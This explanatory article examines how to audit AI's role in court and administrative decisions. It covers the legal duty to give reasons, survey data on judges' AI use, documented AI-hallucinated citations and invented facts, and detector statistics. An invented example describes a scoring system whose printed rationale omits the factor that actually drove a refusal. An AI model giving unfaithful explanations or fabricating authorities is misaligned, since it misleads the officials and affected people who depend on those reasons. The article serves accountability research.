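# Auditing the reasoning of AI systems used in legal and administrative decisions

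## What are the reasons for a decision, and where does AI enter them?

When a court decides a dispute, or a public authority refuses a permit or withdraws a benefit, it usually owes the people affected a written explanation, signed by a judge or official. The losing side reads it to see whether an appeal is worth the money, and a higher court examines it if the appeal goes ahead. Many of the people who write these explanations now use AI software known as decision-support systems. These systems score applications, sort cases into queues, summarise files, look up precedents and draft whole paragraphs, while a human still formally decides. Auditing the reasoning behind such a decision means finding out afterwards, usually from outside, what produced the result and whether the signed reasons account for it.

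The law on giving reasons is much older than AI software and developed around human decision-makers. Most of the first half of this section also applies to decisions made without computers.

### What a reasoned decision contains

An invented case and statute illustrate the parts. Mira, a warehouse worker, applies to renew her residence permit. The statute allows renewal for anyone with a "stable and sufficient" income over the past twelve months. Mira earned more than the minimum over the year but had no job in March and April. An official refuses to renew her permit.

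In a properly reasoned refusal, the official first states the facts she found, namely what Mira earned and her two months without wages. She then states the rule and, where its wording is open to interpretation, how she reads it, for instance that a gap of more than six weeks makes an income unstable. She also answers the main point in Mira's favour, that the yearly total exceeds the minimum and the new contract is permanent. If the letter only repeated the statute and announced the result, Mira could not tell whether the official had missed the contract or had read it and thought it irrelevant, and the two mistakes call for different appeals.

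How much detail the official must give depends on the case. In *Save Britain's Heritage v Number 1 Poultry Ltd*, a 1991 planning dispute, Lord Bridge refused to set a general standard and said that the detail required depends on the nature of the issues. A committee of the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, may need to give only a short statement, according to the summary in Global Health Rights' *Stefan v. General Medical Council*. The law requires the official to give a justification that connects the facts to the rule, but she never has to give a causal history of how she came to write it, such as an account of her training, her mood or her brain activity.

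### What the duty is for

In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, a 1999 English case recounted in the New Law Journal, Lord Justice Henry gave two purposes for stating the reasons for a decision. Fairness requires that the parties know why they won or lost, and having to write reasons concentrates the mind, so the decision is more likely to rest on the evidence. Legal scholars add that reasons restrain arbitrary power and give the public some grounds for trusting judges, who are unelected in many countries.

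A drafting tool affects these two purposes differently. If software writes an accurate account of why Mira lost, she can still use it to decide whether to appeal. But having to give reasons disciplines the decision-maker only if they write the reasons themselves or check the draft as carefully as if they had written it.

### The duty in five legal systems

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial and does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as requiring courts to give them. The leading example is *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), whose facts the Estonian human-rights guide Inimõigustegiid summarises. A landlord wanted to evict the tenant of a bar in Madrid over gaming machines. The tenant replied that the machines had been there for almost 28 years and that the time limit for suing was 15 years. The Spanish court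 ruled for the landlord without addressing the time limit. That argument, if correct, would have ended the case, and Article 6 requires a court to address such arguments. A court may ignore arguments that could not change the outcome, and in some situations it may simply adopt the lower court's reasoning.

The European Union has a separate rule for its own administration. Article 41 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to reasons, and EU case law requires those reasons to state the considerations of fact and law that determined the decision. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, explains that the duty exists so that individuals can challenge decisions and courts can review them. It concludes that the duty remains a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI but leaves several matters unclear. At the national level,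 Germany and Denmark have general statutory duties to give reasons for administrative decisions, and France has had a statute on the subject since 1979.

English law was more hesitant to require reasons. *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993) concerned four men serving mandatory life sentences for murder. Because the judge had no choice of sentence, the real decision lay with the Home Secretary, who set the minimum period each man would serve as punishment. The men could work out their periods, which ranged from 11 years to as much as 20, but did not know why the minister had chosen them. Lord Mustill said they wanted reasons partly out of an ordinary human wish to be told, and partly so that they could point out errors to the minister or in court. He reasoned that Parliament grants powers on the understanding that ministers will use them fairly, and that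 a person can seldom argue usefully against a decision without knowing what counts against him. The House of Lords held that the prisoners were entitled to reasons.

*Doody* did not create a duty to give reasons for every public decision. A judgment in the BAILII collection of British case law cites Lord Mustill himself for the accepted view that English law contains no such general duty. Judges have found exceptions where fairness demands them, but they have also declined to add more. In *Hasan v Secretary of State for Trade & Industry*, heard in 2008, the claimant needed the Court of Appeal to widen the circumstances in which authorities must publish reasons, and it refused. An English applicant whom a machine has sorted or scored may therefore first have to establish that the authority owes them reasons.

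Reasons matter more in Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) concerned a man born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. A child born in Canada is normally a citizen, except for children of diplomats and other representatives or employees of a foreign government. The Registrar of Citizenship applied the exception to him and cancelled his certificate. The Court held that this was unreasonable because the exception did not cover children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges and immunities. It also used the case to restate how judicial review works, in which a court checks whether an authority decided lawfully without deciding the matter afresh. The reviewing court normally asks whether the decision was reasonable, which requires more than a defensible outcome. Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the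 outcome, according to a passage of the judgment reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*. *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov* points out that a court also may not rescue a badly reasoned decision by writing a better justification itself.

Later Canadian judges have applied this strictly. In *Pepa v. Canada*, discussed in Mondaq's *Don't Just Do It—Justify It*, a decision failed partly because the decision-maker had relied on precedents without justifying why they applied to the case. A research tool can supply a precedent in seconds, but the official must still justify why it applies.

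The American rule dates from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares in it while the Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no dishonesty, but it made the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest because it believed earlier court decisions barred people in their position from such trading. The Supreme Court found no such bar in those decisions. The Commission also offered the Court a different argument, based on its long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. That might have been a good reason, but the Court refused to uphold the order on it because the Commission had not relied on it when making the order.

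An appeal court may affirm a lower court's correct result despite a wrong reason, since sending the case back would be a waste. It has less freedom with an agency's decision, because it cannot make a policy judgment that belongs to the agency. The US Supreme Court (1943) added that it did not require the agency's reasons to be polished or take any particular form. The rule also did not guarantee the managers a better result. The Commission reconsidered, rewrote its rationale and reached the same outcome, and the Supreme Court let the order stand on the second appeal.

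Under both *Vavilov* and *Chenery*, whether a decision survives review depends on the written reasons for it. If software drafted those reasons and the official adopted them, the grounds in the software's draft may determine whether a court upholds the decision.

### Formal and substantive duties

Legal scholars distinguish a formal duty to give reasons from a substantive one. A formal duty requires a judge's reasons to address the essential arguments, and the reviewing court does not ask whether those reasons are correct. The European Convention sets a minimum of this kind. A substantive duty requires more detailed and robust reasoning, and the usual examples are Brazil and Mexico.

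The difference matters more once a language model, an AI system that produces text from a written instruction (a prompt), can write the reasons. It can produce findings, a rule and a reply to every argument far faster than Mira's official could. That text may well satisfy a formal duty, even if its interpretation of the statute is poor. A substantive duty gives the reviewing court more to test, but the court is still testing the quality of the text, and a good text can come from an official who thought hard about Mira's contract or from one who clicked "accept".

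### Where AI enters

Decision-support systems differ a good deal in how they work and in which part of a decision they affect. Mira's file could pass through all of the following.

The oldest systems apply fixed rules of the form "if this, then that". For example, a program adds up Mira's wages and checks whether the total exceeds the minimum. Anyone with access to the code can follow each step, and errors usually come from how someone wrote the rule.

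**Risk scores** come from statistical models that learn from past cases which features went together with some outcome, then give each new case a number. Criminal courts in several countries use them to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and an immigration office might use them to estimate the chance that an application contains false information. Nobody wrote a rule for the result, so the code may contain no statement that corresponds to a reason.

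**Triage.** Software can sort cases without recommending an outcome. It might send Mira's application to a fast-track team or to a team that looks for fraud. Both teams apply the same statute, but the fraud team has more time for her file and has been primed to find something wrong with it.

**Summaries.** A language model condenses a long file into a page, and the official decides from that page. If the summary leaves out the permanent contract, the official may never weigh it. Summaries can also contain inventions. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US federal judges, one of whom repeated a colleague's account of a transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. An error like that can go straight into the findings of fact.

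**Research.** A tool may search a database of statutes and judgments, or answer a legal question directly. Another judge in the survey described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI system write a memo on a question she had just researched. Ten of the 11 cases it cited did not exist. Tools that draw on a legal database reduce this risk, but they can still misstate what a real case decided.

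**Drafting.** Finally, a language model can write all or part of the letter or judgment, from a prompt that may or may not state the outcome. An official who has decided to refuse and asks for a clear letter is using the model only for wording, but one who asks what the letter should say has handed over part of the decision.

Legislators have tried to divide this range. The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help judges to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to facts, but not if they do ancillary work such as anonymising judgments. Scholars have found it hard to place the boundary, for instance with software that allocates cases to judges. Mira's triage shows why, since sorting files looks like office administration but affects what happens to the files marked suspicious.

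### What moved the model, what the model printed, what the official signed

Now suppose the immigration office uses a system that reads each application, gives it a score from 0 to 100 and drafts a letter. If the score is above 70, the draft is a refusal. Mira's application scores 78. Next to the score, the system prints a one-line explanation, "irregular income, March and April". The official looks at the file, agrees that there is a gap, tidies the draft and signs it.

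An auditor with access to the system runs counterfactual tests, in which she runs the same application again with one feature changed. She first fills in the missing wages for March and April. The score is 76, and the system still drafts a refusal. She then restores the gap and changes the number of addresses Mira has had in two years from four to one. The score falls to 52, and the system drafts an approval.

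The number of addresses, unlike the income gap, is therefore an operative factor, meaning a feature of the case that changes the output when it alone changes. The printed line about irregular income is the model rationale, which is an AI system's explanation of its own output. The official's signed letter contains the stated reasons. Researchers call the degree to which a model rationale reports the operative factors its faithfulness. In Mira's case faithfulness is low, because the rationale leaves out the only operative factor the test found.

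Someone who had only the printed line and the letter would find that they agree, but this would not confirm the printed line, because the letter began as the system's own draft. The agreement shows little more than that the official kept the subject of the draft, and it provides no information about the addresses.

The test also has limits. It establishes which features affected the software's output, but the official made the decision. She may have checked the payslips herself and might have refused Mira without the software. Changing one feature at a time can also miss things. If the gap and the addresses were each enough to push the score above 70, correcting either one alone would leave the refusal in place, and the auditor would find no operative factor although both counted against Mira.

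The stated reason may also be legally sound, since Mira did have a gap and the statute does require a stable income. The counterfactual test cannot settle the separate question of whether a sound reason is enough when something else produced the result.

### How many judges use these tools?

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire about AI use to 502 US federal judges. They chose the judges at random from a population of 1,738, in proportion to the four types they covered (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals). They received 112 responses, a rate of 22.3%. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. Legal products such as Westlaw's AI research were more popular than general chatbots.

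The purposes for which judges use AI matter more here than the totals. The 110 judges who answered that question ticked uses from a list. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Use in the judge's own work | Share | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
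| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

The figure for drafting orders and opinions rests on two people. Thomsen (2026), in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, reported for Bloomberg Law that the vast majority of judges said their use of AI does not affect their rulings. The data don't support that claim, because the questionnaire did not ask about it. Few judges ticked "inform decisions", but leaving that option blank does not amount to denying any influence. Nearly a third of judges use AI for legal research, which determines the precedents a judge has in front of her when she writes.

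The answers are also a little inconsistent. When asked what they use AI for, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had said "never" for every tool. Fifteen judges account for the difference, and three of them had reported weekly use. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot, or use the tools so little that they don't count it. Some may also think of an AI-assisted search on Westlaw as using Westlaw rather than AI.

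A larger problem is the 390 judges who did not respond. The published margin of error, 9 percentage points either way for a question on which the answers split evenly, covers only chance variation in who was sampled. Judges who use AI may also have been more willing to take part, or more reluctant to admit using it. The share of users in the sample would be 14% if none of the judges who did not respond had ever used a tool, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but the range is wide enough that "60% of federal judges" should not be quoted as a fact about the whole bench. Only six appeals judges responded, too few to support any estimate for that group. The survey did not cover state judges, who are the majority in the United States, or officials like Mira's, and use may have grown since December 2025.

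Judges also reported that staff, such as law clerks, used AI for legal research in 39.8% of chambers, somewhat more than the share of judges who did so themselves. Jaitley and colleagues think this figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because judges may not know what their clerks do. About one in four judges had no official policy on such use. Asked to describe how others in chambers used AI, one judge wrote "I don't know", and another was not certain whether they used it at all. Judges who don't know whether their staff used AI cannot disclose that use, even if a court's rules require it.

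## What can published decisions reveal about AI's part in them?

An outsider who suspects that software helped to write a decision often has only the decision to examine, and the signed text may not mention AI. The outsider can look for mistakes. Text from language models sometimes includes people, quotations and precedents that do not exist, which lawyers call hallucinations. A reader can check many of these against public documents, without access to the software.

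### The Mississippi restraining order

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training and limits how they may discuss race, sex and related subjects. A group of teachers, students and parents sued in June. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal district judge, granted them a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that stops officials from enforcing a law until the court has fully heard both sides.

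Much of the order was false or unsupported. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the judge named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and a student union at Jackson State University. He quoted the statute as banning "critical race theory", "institutional bias" and two other things, but none of the four phrases appears in it. He stated that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law, although nobody had given the court evidence of that. He also cited declarations (written statements offered as evidence) from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist".

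The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The court removed the order from its public docket, the list of filings in a case, and posted a corrected version with the old date and no explanation. When the state asked the court to restore the original to the docket as a superseded order, Wingate refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical". The appeal judges later wrote that they were lucky the state had attached a copy of the original to one of its motions (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit runs, and incorporated the corrected order into it by reference.

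Nobody outside Judge Wingate's chambers yet knew that AI was involved, though many people guessed. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the judge in October 2025 to ask whether it was. Grassley (2025) also contrasted the case with another of Wingate's, in which a lawyer suspected of filing a brief with AI-made citations had to explain under oath how the errors had occurred.

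Wingate (2025) replied in a letter of 21 October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that answers questions from material it finds online, to synthesise public information on the docket. Staff had posted an early draft by mistake on 20 July, before the usual review and citation checks. By "clerical" he had meant that nobody had confirmed certain information, and that the core legal reasoning and the result were unaffected. He had since arranged for a second clerk to review every draft and for staff to attach a printout of every cited case. He defended removing the original, saying that people might otherwise cite a flawed draft, and said that the clerk's office would keep a copy.

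This letter is the only direct evidence of how AI was used in preparing the order. It contains neither the clerk's prompt nor Perplexity's output, so a reader cannot tell which passages came from the tool. The judge also did not explain how a summary of the docket could have introduced plaintiffs who were not in the case.

The letter also doesn't mention an error in the corrected order, which was still in force when he wrote it. The order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* as a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, but no such case exists. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, according to Robinson, but it stayed in the corrected order and so became part of the injunction. The appeal judges took it up at a hearing on 31 August 2026, more than 13 months after the order. Brewer (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Judge Hints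 Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one judge asked whether the panel could confidently find that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

On 22 October 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and sent the case to a different judge, a step it describes as extraordinary. Under one of its two tests for reassignment, extracted in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the court asks whether the first judge would find it hard to set aside views based on findings that turned out to be wrong, whether a change of judge would protect public respect for the courts, and whether that benefit outweighs the burden of starting again. On the first question, Judge Jerry Smith relied on the fact that Wingate, the first judge, had corrected his order by cutting out the invented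 facts without explaining why it should stand without them. Smith thought an embarrassed judge would be tempted to show that he had been right all along.

Wingate's claim that the errors made no difference resembles a counterfactual test. He maintained that the order still follows without the false plaintiffs, quotations and declarations, and he reached the same result after removing them. But he had already announced that result, and changing it would have meant admitting a serious mistake, so reaching it again is weak evidence that the false material had never mattered. The corrected text cannot settle the question either, because he could have signed it whether or not the false material had swayed him.

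The ruling has limits as a precedent on AI. Smith also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, which would have made the injunction vulnerable whoever drafted it. He could not say where those errors came from, and wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. Only two of the three judges supported his harshest passages. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the order, according to the text reproduced in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). The panel imposed no penalty on Wingate and left open whether the statute is constitutional. The consequence for the people affected is still substantial because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), parts of the law can take effect once the time for seeking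 a rehearing has run out or the court has refused one.

### Orders that one of the parties drafted

In Mississippi the AI text came from the judge's own staff, but it can also come from outside the court. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, then sign it with or without changes. The practice saves time and long predates AI, but it means that a lawyer for one side may have written the first version of the stated reasons.

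Three Black former employees of Henry County Schools in Georgia sued for race discrimination. The school district asked the trial judge to dismiss the lawsuits, but the judge refused in an order that the plaintiffs' attorney had written. On 10 June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals found several legal errors in the order, including a citation to at least one case that it described as hallucinated by generative AI. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the appeal judges called it "troubling" that the lawyer had submitted such a draft and "regrettable" that the trial court had not noticed. They reversed parts of the decision, vacated the ruling on the federal discrimination claims and sent the case back. They also referred to a case from earlier in the year in which the Georgia Supreme Court had dealt with invented citations, and urged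 trial courts to read the parties' proposed orders carefully.

A judge who signs an order that a lawyer drafted with AI could truthfully answer "never" to every question in the survey of federal judges, since the judge may not have opened an AI tool. A rule that requires judges to disclose their own use of AI would not cover the order either. The signature shows only the judge's part in the order, not the lawyer's or the model's.

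The Henry County plaintiffs were also hurt by their own lawyer's draft, because they had won on the motion to dismiss and then had to argue the federal claims again. A side that gives a judge false reasons therefore risks its own victory, which gives lawyers some incentive to check them. That risk doesn't help the other side until someone appeals.

### The immunologist and the robot panels

Administrative decisions get less scrutiny than court orders because there is often no opposing lawyer to read them, so the person most likely to notice an error is the recipient.

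In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, who has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from the Sorbonne and was a research fellow at McMaster University when she applied. The department said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The duties listed in its letter were not hers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), which was following a report in the Toronto Star. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset, quotes the letter as listing "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels.

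Unlike Wingate's orders, the refusal came with a notice about AI. The Toronto Star believed it was the first refusal in which the department had explicitly mentioned that generative AI had supported the processing of the application. This makes the case unusually informative. The notice establishes that the department used a language model somewhere in the process, but it does not identify the sentences that the model produced, so it does not quite prove what the headlines claimed. Wiring control circuits is a real job duty, and Adé would have received the same letter if an officer had pasted a paragraph from the wrong applicant's file. Given the notice, invention by a model is the likelier explanation, but only the department's own files could rule out a pasting error.

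The department's general description of its tools does not help much. According to *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*, the department told Alota that it uses AI to triage applications, generate summaries for officers and run chatbots, and that trained officers make the final decisions after a full human review. A full review of Adé's file is hard to reconcile with the letter she got. Nobody who had read her application could have taken her for an electrician, but an officer who had read only a summary or trusted a draft too readily might have.

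Canada now sends the officer's decision notes with the refusal letter, which makes refusals easier to check, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). An applicant can compare the two texts, and a duty that appears in the letter but not in the notes would suggest that it was added when the letter was drafted. The comparison is only useful if the two texts have separate origins. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes a tool called Chinook that helps Canadian officers review application information and prepare reasons. If the same software fed both the notes and the letter, their agreement would be no more reassuring than the agreement between Mira's printout and her refusal.

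### A phantom quotation with no known author

Nine months after Adé's refusal, a Canadian court dealt with an invented authority in a case where nobody had shown that AI was involved.

The man in *Horvath v. Canada* had lived in Canada as a refugee since 2016. The government then learned that Hungary had convicted him of harassing a former partner between 2015 and 2017. He said he had known nothing about it, and that the police force he used to work for had invented the charges in retaliation. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, took away his status. Under Article 1F(b) of the Refugee Convention, a person who committed "a serious non-political crime" before being admitted as a refugee does not qualify for protection, so the case depended on whether harassment is serious enough. The tribunal member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian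 courts had consistently held criminal harassment to be such a crime, but did not name the case. On 3 November 2026 Judge Angus Grant of the Federal Court ruled that the quotation appears nowhere in the court's judgments, and sent the matter back to the tribunal.

The error mattered to Grant because the member had quoted a "phantom" decision on the pivotal question, and the invented words appeared to settle it. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, quotes him as saying that a forgotten citation to a real judgment would have been inconsequential. An accurate paraphrase without a citation would not have concerned him much either.

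Grant also found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come into existence, but he did not need to find out. This fits *Vavilov*, under which the court examines the reasons the decision-maker gave. A reason that rests on a non-existent judgment fails whether the error came from a chatbot, an official's faulty memory or a garbled note. This greatly helps people challenging a decision, who can win without proving anything about software, but it also makes *Horvath* nearly useless as evidence about AI.

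The available evidence on the cause is mixed. Peter Ivanyi, the refugee's lawyer, said that the question of AI never came up and that he does not believe a tool was involved. He thinks the member was careless and misunderstood the large volume of case law that the government had given the tribunal. The tribunal's parent body says that it directs members not to use AI for their decisions. Neither statement rules out AI use, because the direction shows only what members are supposed to do, and a lawyer's opinion cannot replace an examination of the file. Still, an auditor who counted *Horvath* as an AI case because it looks like one would have no evidence for doing so.

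### Errors without AI, and AI without errors

People made citation errors long before language models existed, and some of their errors look much like AI errors. In June 2024, for example, the Fifth Circuit published a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings and warning that "I used AI" would be no excuse. The notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B) of the federal appeal rules for this duty, but that rule concerns forms in certain bankruptcy appeals. The court almost certainly meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on disciplining lawyers. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* found no evidence that AI caused the mistake, and a missing digit is enough to explain it. A large law firm then repeated the wrong rule in its own analysis, and another judge also referred to it.

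False statements are harder to explain as slips when they are more detailed and fluent, so a missing digit is a weaker sign of AI use than 11 invented plaintiffs. The quotation in *Horvath* falls somewhere between the two, because a person who remembers the gist of several judgments might well put that gist in quotation marks.

The known cases are also weak evidence of how often judges use AI. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of AI hallucinations in court cases around the world. According to The Washington Times (2025), it held nearly 250 cases in August 2025, four of which involved rulings by judges. He knew of others in Latin America but had been unable to track them down. By the time of the Henry County ruling, the database had passed 1,600 entries, most of them about lawyers and litigants. Judges may use these tools less, or check them better. Their errors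 may also be caught less often, because an opposing lawyer is paid to look for mistakes in a brief, while a judgment may have no such reader once the losing side has given up.

What comes to light depends largely on chance. The errors in a New Jersey ruling surfaced only because lawyers in another case wanted to cite it as precedent and found it was wrong. Even when someone finds an error, it usually takes an admission to establish the cause. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. Wingate was one of two federal judges who acknowledged, in reply to Grassley, that their staff had used AI to prepare faulty orders, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. Both said the decisions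 had skipped the usual review.

That shared explanation implies that careful checking, though good for the parties, also removes the only trace of AI use that an outsider can see. If the Mississippi draft had been properly reviewed, a second clerk would have compared the list of plaintiffs with the complaint, looked up the statute, searched for *Cousins* without finding it and removed everything false. The order might still have kept the structure, emphasis and selection of arguments that Perplexity gave it, and no reader could have known that they came from an AI system.

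Mira's refusal letter contains no false statements, and even a close reading would not reveal that a machine had drafted it or that her addresses had raised the score. Errors can reveal AI text that nobody checked properly, but they can't help identify accurate AI text, and there is no reason to think accurate AI text is less common.

### Searching many decisions with a detector

Since single decisions reveal so little about AI's part in them, a researcher might look for patterns across thousands. AI-text detectors are programs trained on writing by people and by language models. They score a new text by how closely it resembles the machine-written examples. Because they respond to the choice and order of words, they can in principle identify machine-written text even when it contains no errors.

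One way to use such methods is to estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection without judging any single document. Weixin Liang and colleagues did this in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). They compared how often particular words occur in human text and in model-written text, then calculated which mixture of the two best reproduced the word frequencies in a later batch. They estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially altered about 18 per cent of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies in the United States, up to 24 per cent in corporate press releases and nearly 14 per cent in United Nations press releases. The same method could produce an estimate for a court's output, but a losing party could not use it to find out whether her own judgment was affected.

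The other way is to flag individual documents, where the main problem is false positives, meaning human texts flagged as machine-written. How common they are depends on who is writing. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and other colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them. Detectors have improved since then, but the result shows that an error rate measured on one kind of writing may not hold for another. Legal writing is unusual because judges reuse standard paragraphs and many of them write in a language other than their first.

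Even a detector with a low error rate can mislead if AI drafting is rare. Suppose language models drafted 200 of a court's 10,000 published decisions, and a detector flags 180 of those 200 (90 per cent) and misses 20. If its false-positive rate is 1 in 800, it also wrongly flags about 12 of the 9,800 decisions that people wrote, so about 94 per cent of its flags are correct. If the rate is 1 in 100, it wrongly flags 98, and only about 65 per cent of its flags are correct.

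The share of correct flags changes even more with the amount of AI drafting, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. The figures below use the same 90 per cent detection rate.

| AI-drafted decisions out of 10,000 | Flags that are correct, at 1 false positive in 800 | Flags that are correct, at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 15% |
| 200 | 94% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 96% |

About 2 per cent of the federal judges in the survey said they use AI to draft documents filed in cases. Those judges presumably don't use it every time, so the share of federal judges' decisions drafted with AI could easily be closer to the top row than the middle one. In that case, most of the judges whose decisions the weaker detector flagged would not have used AI to draft them.

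A researcher who only wants the overall share can correct for these errors. Call the true share of AI-drafted decisions *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *e*. The share of decisions that the detector flags, *f*, is then

*f* = *dp* + *e*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*d* − *e*).

With the weaker detector, *f* is 278 in 10,000, or 2.78 per cent. Subtracting 1 per cent and dividing by 0.89 recovers the true 2 per cent. But the correction is reliable only if the rates used in it are accurate. If the detector's false-positive rate on judgments is really 2 per cent, it will flag 376 decisions, and a researcher who still assumes 1 per cent will estimate that AI drafted 310 decisions instead of the true 200.

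Courts are a good place to measure that rate because they have archives of old judgments. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and hardly any judge can have used a language model for drafting before then, so nearly every flag on an older judgment is a false positive. The test needs a lot of judgments. If a detector flags none of 800 old ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 270, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, about 83 per cent of the flags in the middle row would be correct, compared with 94 per cent at 1 in 800. Auditors can also use the archives to compare each judge's writing with his or her own earlier work, which protects judges whose natural style resembles a model's.

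The detection rate is harder to establish, and the 90 per cent used here is an assumption. Measuring it would require a set of real judgments known to contain AI drafting, and courts do not label them. Researchers can test the detector on imitation judgments written by a model, but these are unedited. A judge who rewrites half of a draft leaves a much fainter pattern, so the detector will tend to miss the judges who revised most.

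A more basic limit, which better detectors would not remove, is that detectors respond only to wording. Far more of the surveyed judges use AI for legal research than for drafting. If a judge finds her precedents with an AI tool but writes every sentence herself, her decision will pass any detector, even though the tool may have changed the outcome. A detector may also flag a judge who had firmly decided the case before asking a model to tidy her prose, when the model changed nothing that matters to the parties. Risk scores and triage leave no wording for a detector to examine.

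### An experiment on judges' sources

A researcher can test whether a source influences what judges cite by varying the source and checking whether the judgments change. Neil Thompson, Brian Flanagan and colleagues did this with Wikipedia in *Trial by Internet* (2022). Ireland suited the experiment because its courts follow precedent and Wikipedia had articles on very few Irish Supreme Court decisions. Law students wrote more than 150 new articles, and the researchers put a randomly chosen half online and held back the rest for comparison.

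The result is persuasive because the researchers chose at random which articles to publish. Important cases attract both Wikipedia articles and citations from judges, so simply comparing cases with and without articles would not show whether the articles led to the citations. Here the two groups differed, apart from chance, only in whether the public could read the article. Later judgments cited the cases with a published article over 20 per cent more often. The increase came mainly from the High Court, which hears cases at first instance, with little sign of it in the higher courts. The researchers also compared the language of the judgments with that of the articles, and found signs that the articles had affected how judges described the cases as well as which ones they cited.

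The experiment detected Wikipedia's influence without needing judges to admit to reading it or a detector to recognise its style. A reader of any one of these judgments would have seen an ordinary citation to a real and relevant case. If a published article raises citations by 20 per cent, about one in six of the citations to those cases would not otherwise exist, but nobody can say which ones. A barrister or a judge's assistant may also have read the article and passed the case on, and the experiment does not distinguish this from a judge reading it directly. The citation may not have affected the result, since the judge might have reached the same decision with a different precedent.

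A court could adapt this design to AI research tools by giving a new tool to half of its judges, chosen at random, and comparing which precedents the two groups cite and how often each side wins. The comparison would include the effects of accurate AI output, which a search for errors would miss. It would need the court's cooperation, enough judges to separate an effect from chance, and some way to stop the other half from using similar tools on their own. It would describe the court's decisions only on average, so Mira would still not know what had happened to her file.

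### What outsiders cannot read

All of these methods need published decisions, and many decisions, such as refusal letters sent to applicants, are never published. Adé's case became known because she let a newspaper print the details of her career, and most people in her position have reasons to keep quiet. An auditor could not reliably estimate AI's part in immigration decisions from court judgments alone, because people who go to court differ from those who give up. They have more money, better lawyers or a more obvious error to complain about.

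Published decisions can also disappear. Wingate's first order was public for about three days, and a researcher who downloaded the docket in August 2025 would have found the corrected version under the original date. Researchers studying errors in judgments have to collect judgments continuously and keep old versions, because a court that corrects a text tends to remove the evidence of the error.

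French law also limits how published decisions can be used. The article of a March 2019 justice reform that dealt with publishing court decisions also banned reusing the identity data of judges and court registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their real or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The legislature was concerned about companies that profile judges for litigants, for instance by calculating how often each one rejects asylum appeals, and that such rankings could put pressure on judicial independence.

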